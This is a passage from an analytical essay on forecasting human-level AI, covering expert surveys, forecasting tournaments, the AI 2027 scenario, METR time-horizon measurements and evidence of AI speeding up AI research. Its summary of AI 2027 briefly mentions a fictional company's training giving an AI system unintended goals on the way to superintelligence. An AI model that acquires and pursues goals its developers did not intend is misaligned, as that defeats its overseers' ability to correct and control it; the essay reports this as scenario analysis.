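Bostrom acknowledged that the software was much harder to predict. He argued that it must be possible in principle, since human beings are intelligent, and described two ways of copying the brain. Neuroscientists might learn enough about the brain's structure and learning rules to build a system that could be taught like a toddler. This required continued rapid progress in computational neuroscience, a field that Bostrom described as only about fifteen years old. Alternatively, nanomachines might take a frozen brain apart and record every connection so that a computer could simulate it. This depended on molecular manufacturing, so it was at least as doubtful as Drexler's factory.

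Nordmann's distinction between physical and technical possibility applies here, because brains show that matter can be intelligent but not that engineers can build an intelligent machine. Still, the hardware trend was real, and Bostrom had at least a rough account of how the software might be developed. On that evidence, human-level AI by 2050 deserved some attention from philosophers in 2007, but it did not justify anything as drastic as changing the criminal law. Nordmann was right that the quoted argument did not show that the prediction deserved even this much attention, but he went too far in calling it "incredible".

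Events have since made Bostrom's prediction look more plausible. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and by May 2026 a model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, succeeding four times out of five. Bostrom's claim about 2050 is still open. Neither of the routes he described produced these systems. Companies built them by training artificial neural networks, which only loosely resemble the brain, on enormous amounts of text. Bostrom had allowed for methods that nobody had yet thought of, and he correctly expected a system that learns instead of one fully written by programmers. The argument Nordmann quoted is still weak, because it would have supported many worse predictions equally well.

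### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that the most common forecast was 15 to 25 years ahead. It also reported that experts contradicted one another considerably, and that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of amateurs and from earlier predictions that had already failed.

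The comparison with amateurs turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column describing how each person arrived at a prediction. One of its labels, "expert authority", covered both experts who relied on intuition and amateurs who cited experts. Some people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, had made several predictions and so were counted as both experts and amateurs. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong calculated new figures for four groups.

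| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected it in 75 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, but the table can't show which of them knew more. People who expect success soon are more likely to choose a career in building general AI, so the first group may have been optimistic before they were experts. Armstrong also described the data as "incredibly sparse".

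AI Impacts, a research project that Grace leads, gave other reasons for doubting the predictions in *Accuracy of AI Predictions*. One is that they differ by about a century, so many must be wrong, although the whole set might still be informative. Another is that older predictions, apart from the very oldest, have much the same distribution as recent ones, as would happen if people kept saying "twenty years" without learning from earlier failures.

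*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, by Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, examined five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave the field its name, Kurzweil's predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and philosophers' arguments that machines could not be intelligent. It concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that models were better than expert judgement. A model such as Bostrom's hardware forecast has the advantage that readers can change its assumptions, which they cannot do with a bare estimate of "twenty years". Someone who thought computers would improve more slowly could set the doubling time to three years, and the date would move from 2018 to 2025.

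### Asking the researchers

People who publish a date for human-level AI are unlikely to be typical of their field, so later investigators surveyed large groups of researchers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a median estimate of a 50 per cent chance of its arrival by 2040–2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075.

AI Impacts has run the largest surveys, asking people who had published at leading AI conferences and in similar venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and reports on a fourth survey, for 2024. The first three surveys used almost identical questions, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so their answers are comparable.

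AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave an even chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by about 2061. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the next one, a little over a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys, which probably explains much of the change. The researchers were right to respond to new evidence, but such a large shift also suggests that the earlier dates had little basis. Another surprise or disappointment may move the forecast just as far.

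AI Impacts also put the question another way, asking when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The median answer was 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. The 2023 date is 69 years later than the one for every task, and the two are very hard to reconcile. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation too.

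One possible explanation is that the word "occupation" makes people think of particular jobs, such as surgeon or nursery teacher, and the hardest one determines the date. Suppose there are 100 occupations, and a researcher gives each a 99 per cent chance of being automatable by 2060. If the chances were independent, the probability that all of them would be automatable by then would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The real chances are surely not independent, since one advance could affect many jobs, but someone who pictures the jobs separately will notice ways for the prediction to fail that someone who pictures a single very intelligent machine may miss.

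Neither date is obviously right. Depending on which one they quote, journalists can accurately cite the same survey as showing that researchers expect human-level AI in the 2040s or in the next century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys. It also warns that people who are optimistic about AI may be overrepresented. AI Impacts looked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most groups had responded at similar rates, but that comparison can't detect optimism that led people into the field.

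### What the forecasters of 2022 missed

Nobody can yet check a predicted date such as 2047, so the Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure how well people predict AI over shorter periods. In 2022 it held a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting events in general. They answered 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened for the 38 questions that could be settled first.

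The 38 included four about AI's results on particular tests. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened.

| What AI was tested on | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
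| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Good forecasters will sometimes see an event happen that they gave a 2 per cent chance. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to excuse, but these all came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so a person who missed that one development would have done badly on all four. The table is therefore good evidence that both groups underestimated language models, but weaker evidence of how they would forecast some other kind of AI.

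The same forecasters were too optimistic about two climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. Albright and the US Army's scientists had found forecasts about information technology more accurate than forecasts about physical devices, but here both kinds were wrong, the first too pessimistic and the second too optimistic. The forecasters may have allowed too little time for equipment to be paid for, built and connected.

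Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the existing trend. The comparison favors the rules a little, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend. Anyone who reports an expert's forecast of AI could usefully include the trend and ask why the expert's forecast differs.

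The tournament will also test forecasts of human-level AI itself. Participants estimated the chance that Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The experts put it at 9 per cent and the superforecasters at 1 per cent.

### A panel that answers every month

In 2025 the institute began regularly surveying 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the great majority of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than heads of AI companies suggest when they warn that superintelligence is imminent.

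The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's dates for AGI, which it collected in April and May 2026. To count, a commercially available system has to meet two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
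- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The panellists estimated the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The median probability was 80 per cent among both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

It is easy to overlook the assumption that AGI arrives this century. An even chance by 2050 under that assumption is less than an even chance overall. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 0.8 gives their approximate overall probabilities.

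| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance of human-level AI reaches 50 per cent in about 2057. This is only a rough estimate, because it combines medians from separate answers. The same calculation gives Bostrom's prediction from 2000 about a 40 per cent chance of coming true, under a stricter definition than his. Nordmann could correctly reply that a prediction with a 40 per cent chance in 2026 may have deserved a much lower one in 2007.

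An earlier question to the panel shows how easily people can misread a probability of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and at first reported the experts' answers as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that the experts had been predicting how panellists would later judge the matter. Someone certain of moderate progress could still expect 23 panellists in a hundred to call it rapid. The institute reworded the result, and a commenter on its *Introducing LEAP* thanked it for the change. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, also objected that respondents could choose only from these three scenarios. Even the slow one made AI a capable assistant to human workers, so anybody who expected less had no accurate option.

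### Low on benchmarks, far apart on dates

The panel has continued to underestimate AI's results on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of programming problems, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent within a few weeks of the survey closing. The result is less dramatic as a count of problems, because GPT-5.2 solved five out of 15 and, according to a comment beneath the report, earlier models had solved three between them.

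The median of 2050 might also be much too late. The errors on benchmarks point in that direction, as does a slight shift in the panel's views. Experts who answered both in 2025 and nine months later raised their average estimate of AI's importance by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much.

But a benchmark is a much narrower target than AGI. Researchers choose its questions in advance, a computer or a marking scheme can usually check the answers, and developers can see which ones their systems fail. The panel's definition of AGI includes every non-physical occupation, so a single profession that is hard to automate would delay the date even if machines had surpassed programmers long before. The definition's limit on cost could delay it further. Someone can therefore be badly wrong about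 programming problems and still have a sensible view of when the last office job will be automated. It would be a mistake to bring every AGI date forward by the same proportion as the benchmark dates.

The middle half of the median expert's estimates for the arrival of AGI spans 26 years, from 2039 to 2065. Experts also disagree with one another. In 2025 the panel estimated the probability that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward. The median was 60 per cent, but a quarter of the experts gave 81 per cent or more and another quarter gave 30 per cent or less. Murphy and colleagues found that such disagreement accounted for about half the variation in the forecasts across all the questions. The other half came from the uncertainty each expert expressed, so the range would remain wide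 even if the experts agreed with one another.

A planner can still use a range like this. A university designing a four-year degree in 2026 needs to know only whether general AI might arrive during its students' careers, and nearly all of these surveys suggest that it may well. The choice between 2047 and 2057 doesn't matter for that purpose. A pension fund deciding whether to sell its offices in 2040 needs a much more precise forecast than anyone can give.

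### The dispute over probabilities of extinction

Forecasts of AI's dangers differ much more than forecasts of its arrival. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. It reports that the worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent.

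The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Hansson's "great uncertainty" applies here too, since forecasters have no earlier cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from. They have to rely on personal judgement, and nobody has a record of correct judgements about human extinction.

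The 2022 tournament makes this difficulty worse. Its organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but they found almost no correlation between that accuracy and how worried forecasters were about catastrophe. Only 38 questions had been settled, so they could have missed a weak correlation, and the questions that close in 2030 will provide a better test. Until then, a government can't settle the dispute by listening to the most accurate forecasters.

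Researchers gave similar estimates when the question was worded slightly differently. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 survey used four versions of a question about extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Three produced a median of 5 per cent and the other 10 per cent. One badly worded question therefore cannot explain the whole result, but a group can give consistent answers and still be wrong. Five per cent is also the kind of round number that people choose when they mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about".

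Governments have to decide despite this disagreement, and some decisions are the same across the whole range of risk estimates. Suppose a safety rule would remove a hundredth of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people. If the risk is 20%, as the worried group estimates, the rule saves 0.2 × 0.01 × 8 billion, or 16 million lives on average. At the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, it saves 96,000. Either number could justify the rule if it only requires companies to test their systems before release. If it delays medical research that would have saved a million people, the worried group should still support it and the sceptics should oppose it.

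This reply only partly succeeds, because someone must also estimate how much of the risk the rule would remove, and there is no more evidence for "a hundredth" than for the 20 per cent. An advocate could make almost any rule look worthwhile by choosing a high enough number. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion therefore seems right for expensive or irreversible policies that depend on a particular probability. That doesn't mean governments should ignore the danger. They prepared for mirror bacteria without a probability because biologists could explain how the harm would happen, and they can demand the same kind of explanation from people who warn about AI.

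Comparisons between scenarios may also be more reliable than the probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10 per cent chance if it is rapid. Both figures could be far too high or too low, but optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress adds to the danger because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. A government could act on that reason without trusting either percentage, for example by training inspectors before it needs them.

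### Present harms and distant ones

Nordmann would still ask what the concern about extinction displaces. Ethicists and regulators who study the risk of extinction have less time for harms AI already causes, such as fraud or unfair hiring decisions. How much less depends on how much the two kinds of work overlap.

The panel's answers suggest that some present and future dangers from AI overlap a good deal. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while members of the public put it at 35 per cent. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. AI-assisted hackers already threaten power grids, and defences against them would also be useful against a more capable system later.

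The overlap is much smaller elsewhere. A philosopher who spends a year on whether a superintelligent machine could have its own goals will probably do little to help someone who was refused a loan by a faulty program. Nordmann's objection about opportunity cost still applies to such research, and a funder would have to compare it directly with work on faulty programs.

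## Checking the AI 2027 scenario against events

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, is easier to check than a survey's date of 2047 because it describes almost month by month how its authors thought AI might develop. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027.

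### From coding agents to superintelligence

OpenBrain starts with agents that write code. It uses them to speed up its own research, the research produces better agents, and the cycle repeats. AI 2027 expresses the speedup as a multiplier. At 1.5, a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it.

| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
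| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 outperforms the best human coders | 4 |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

By December 2027 the company has a superintelligence, which "AI 2027" defines as an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

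The multiplier applies only to algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into performance. AI 2027 attributes about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate in the scenario. With a multiplier of 10 in June 2027, overall progress is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times the normal pace, and AI 2027 puts it at about five. The scenario also allows for bottlenecks. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working thirty times as fast, but algorithmic progress only quadruples, partly because experiments still take time and computing power.

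In the scenario, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and OpenBrain's training gives Agent-4 goals the company did not intend. "AI 2027" has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down.

AI 2027 describes its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because they extrapolate existing trends. It says the events of 2027 might plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slow end, they would take until the end of 2031, so a delay of a year or two would not prove the scenario wrong.

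### Why a detailed story is unlikely to come true

Suppose a reader gives each of five steps in the story an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of all five is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Adding three details that each have an even chance, such as a Chinese theft in that particular year, lowers the chance of the whole story to 0.33 × 0.5³, or about 4 per cent. Yet readers may find the longer version more convincing, because the details make it easier to picture.

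This doesn't refute the main claim. Superintelligence could arrive without any theft, or three years later than in the story, so its early arrival must be more likely than this one path. But Nordmann's point about double judgements of plausibility applies. The events of September 2027 may be easy to believe if we assume Agent-3 exists, but that is no evidence that anyone will have built Agent-3 by March.

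In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland acknowledges that vague statements are more likely to be true, but says that working out a specific hypothesis is valuable even if it is unlikely. The authors compare their work to American military exercises about a war over Taiwan. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, and say that telling the whole story made them notice questions they had missed. They also cite a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, which correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. That is an impressive record for one forecaster, though people mostly hear about such scenarios when they turn out to be accurate.

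The best reason Kokotajlo and his colleagues give for making concrete predictions is that others can later work out who was right. Nordmann and Rip had complained that hardly anyone has to answer for what they say about a coming technology. Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave dates and quantities, and offered prizes for rival scenarios.

The title AI 2027 caused some confusion. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot. If someone gives 2027 a 15 per cent chance and spreads the rest thinly over the following decades, 2027 is the most likely year even though there is an 85 per cent chance of a later one. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best coders was 2030.

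### METR's time horizon

The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* describes the two models that produced the dates. One extends a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The other starts from the predicted date for AI to reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds time for the differences between those tasks and a real job.

The trend comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50 per cent. This horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, not how long the model runs.

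Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours at 50 per cent and about 70 minutes at 80 per cent. In May 2026, METR estimated the 50 per cent horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Its 80 per cent horizon was about three hours.

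METR also warned in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. The figures for Opus 4.5 help to explain why. Its two horizons differ by a factor of nearly 11, or 3.4 doublings, so its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, by about 10 percentage points per doubling near the middle of the usual S-shaped curve. If a few unrepresentative tasks shift the measured success rate by 5 points, the estimated horizon changes by about 40 per cent. METR has few tasks at the top of the range, and a model that solves most of them could have a horizon of 20 hours or 100.

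The growth rate is also in dispute. *AI 2027* gave a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2024 and four months from 2024 onwards. METR's January 2026 revision put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 months (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

To extrapolate the trend, one multiplies the doubling time D by the number of doublings between the present horizon and the target:

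time needed = D × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

Kokotajlo thought that a company could do without human software engineers once AI had an 80 per cent horizon of about a working year, rather than the three years he had previously required. From three hours in May 2026, the horizon would have to double about 9.4 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours (log₂(2,000 ÷ 3) ≈ 9.4).

| Doubling time | Horizon of one working year | Horizon of three working years |
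|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Late 2031 | Late 2032 |
| 4 months | Mid-2029 | About the start of 2030 |
| 4 months at first, with each doubling 10 per cent shorter | Mid-2028 | Mid-2028 |

The choice between four and seven months changes the date by more than two years. Tripling the target adds less than a year in every row. The third row gives the earliest dates because the growth speeds up, as *AI 2027* said it might.

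### From test tasks to research

Even a perfect measurement of time horizons would predict automated research only if several other things were true. Success on METR's tasks would have to carry over to tasks that lack a clear goal or a way to check the answer. An AI would need to be good at choosing experiments, a skill called research taste. It would also have to do the research at a reasonable cost, and without waiting so long for experiments that faster coding made little difference.

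A randomised trial by METR is evidence that the first assumption can fail. Experienced open-source developers did some of their work with AI tools from early 2025 and some without. The tasks took longer with AI, although models were improving quickly on coding tests at the time. Rising test scores therefore don't guarantee that a tool is useful. The tools have changed a great deal since then, so the trial is weak evidence of how useful they are in late 2026.

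Kokotajlo and his colleagues came to share some of these doubts. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that using time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They did not know which horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or even whether any finite horizon would. They preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers and extrapolate that. This avoids the problem of artificial tasks, but the speedup is much harder to estimate.

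### The criticism of the timeline model

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025), was the most detailed criticism of the scenario's dates. It examined only the forecast of when AI would outperform the best coders, because the rest of the story depends on that forecast.

Much of his criticism concerned growth that speeds up. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time, all the doublings together take

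4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, however short it was at the start. A modeller who assumes such a curve has therefore largely decided the answer before looking at the data. There is an argument for the assumption, which is that someone who can do a two-year project may need few new skills to do a four-year one. But this supports faster growth at some point, and not any particular rate of acceleration or the idea that it has already begun.

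He also found that a graph the authors had circulated did not show their model's typical output. They agreed, apologised and later replaced it. They also dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth and conceded that their RE-Bench and time-horizon forecasts did not fit together well. In July 2025 they pushed their median forecast back by a year and a half but still treated 2027 as a serious possibility.

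By then Lifland had revised the model once, in early June. titotal thought the new version met some of his objections but that most still stood. His criticism was a good reason to distrust the precision of the dates but a weaker reason to expect slow progress, because a forecast can be right even when the model behind it is poor.

### Grading the predictions for 2025

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events. For each quantity, it estimated the actual rate of change as a fraction of the predicted rate. A score of 1 means that the quantity changed as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means that it changed half as fast.

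AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. On a linear scale, progress was about 0.19 times the predicted pace, or (74.5 − 72) ÷ (85 − 72). OpenAI's annualised revenue was higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The company reached a $500 billion valuation in October, four months later than the scenario's leading company did.

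The authors concluded that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, but this figure depends on how they combined the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave between 58 and 66 per cent. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent. The authors' choice was sensible because computing power matters less than what AI can do with it, but a reader could defend any of these figures.

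The 80 per cent time horizon grew at 66 per cent of the pace shown on the faulty published graph, but at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of the original model. The forecast was therefore either much too fast or almost exactly right, depending on whether the graph or the model counts as the prediction.

They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but admitted that some were easy. For example, their description of how companies train a model's behaviour was already true when they wrote it. Other details were wrong. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they estimated the real lead at no more than two months. AI helped a lot with coding in 2025 but much less with other parts of AI research, and that difference matters more for the rest of the scenario than the revenue figures do.

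The grades for *AI 2027* are self-assessed, so other forecasts are a useful comparison. In a separate survey about AI in 2025, participants predicted a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the result was 81. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the survey's median forecasts were about right on two other benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. *AI 2027* and the survey both overestimated progress on SWE-bench, but the survey forecasts showed no consistent bias across benchmarks.

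A grade for the scenario's pace can be used to recalculate its dates, by dividing each event's predicted time from publication by that pace. In the scenario, 2027 begins 21 months after publication and ends 32 or 33 months after it. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the events of that year would run from about the end of 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 per cent, the direct average of the 15 predictions, they would run from August 2027 to late 2028. But this assumes that the same percentage applies to every stage. The grade for 2025 covers a period when AI was barely speeding up research, so we can't tell from it whether the acceleration in the second half of the scenario will happen.

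### The case for slower change

Narayanan and Kapoor published a rival forecast, *AI as Normal Technology*, in the same month as *AI 2027*. They argue that AI will change society a great deal, but over decades, as electricity did. They think a technology's abilities in the laboratory matter less than how quickly people build useful products with it, learn to rely on them and reorganise their work.

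Factories are the classic example. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which took a generation. Hospitals and courts may be slower still, because mistakes there are serious and the law requires someone to be responsible for them.

This is a strong argument against expecting most jobs to disappear soon after an AI can do them. It is much weaker against the first half of *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain needs only its own staff to use its models, and they are unusually willing to do so and can test code within minutes. The two forecasts disagree most directly about whether research inside an AI company can speed up enormously while the rest of the world is still working out how to use the previous year's models.

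AI revenue exceeded the prediction in *AI 2027*, and forecasters in the 2025 survey underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. But this growth is ambiguous evidence, because a company can buy AI for all its employees without changing how it works, just as a factory owner could buy an electric motor without reorganizing the factory.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

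Anthropic has published several measures of how much AI has sped up its own work. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before they had coding agents, but that the company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. When Anthropic surveyed 130 employees in March, their median estimate was that Mythos Preview quadrupled their output. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

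Such surveys are poor evidence. METR (2026) criticised the small sample, coarse questions and framing of an earlier survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report. METR's previous research had also shown that people are bad at judging their own gains from AI.

Better evidence appeared on 5 November 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining internal data on models, computing power and staff. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

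The estimate rests largely on an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's score on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

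From these figures, one can estimate how fast Anthropic would be progressing if AI were the only thing that had changed:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The same calculation gives 1.24 with METR's low figure of 1.3, and 2.6 with its high figure of 3. The 80 per cent share is a guess, so the true range is wider.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two of METR's own reasons for caution: the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR added that it could also have underestimated future progress, if companies automate more of their research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of analysing the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included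 models from all developers.

Much of the acceleration also comes from models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out, but outsiders can't test them. A jump followed by ordinary growth would be much less alarming than growth that keeps getting faster.

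Outsiders also cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR writes that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

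Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a motive to exaggerate its speed. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, so exaggeration can't easily explain the result. METR takes no payment for such work. METR's report is the best evidence so far that AI is substantially speeding up AI research, but it covers one company and about a year of data.

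### Why twelvefold productivity can mean less than twofold progress

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, overall progress could have increased by much less.

Suppose AI makes a share a of the research go twelve times as fast, and the rest, such as waiting for experiments, takes as long as before. The whole then speeds up by a factor of

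1 ÷ (1 − a + a/12)

This equals 1.7 when a is about 45 per cent. If that share stayed fixed, an infinitely fast AI would raise the factor only to about 1.8, because the other 55 per cent would still take as long as it does now.

*AI 2027* predicts that the share will grow. An AI with good research taste could choose more informative experiments, so a company would need fewer. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. How much of the slow part AI can remove is probably the most important open question about the scenario, and the one with the least public evidence.

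### How the forecasts moved

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, which they put five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect was under 4 per cent.

The five-month lead depends on the method for converting overall progress into the multiplier used in the story. If algorithms account for half of progress, an overall factor of 1.72 corresponds to a multiplier of about 2.4. In the story, the multiplier is 2 with the latest version of Agent-1 and 3 with Agent-2 in January 2027. By this simpler conversion, Anthropic was two or three months ahead in October 2026. Either way, the lead concerns only AI's contribution to research, so it doesn't contradict the earlier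 finding that most measured quantities were behind.

The authors' forecasts have moved a long way in both directions.

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the likeliest year for an AI that outperforms the best coders |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding is 2029, and Lifland's is in the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding is mid-2028 |
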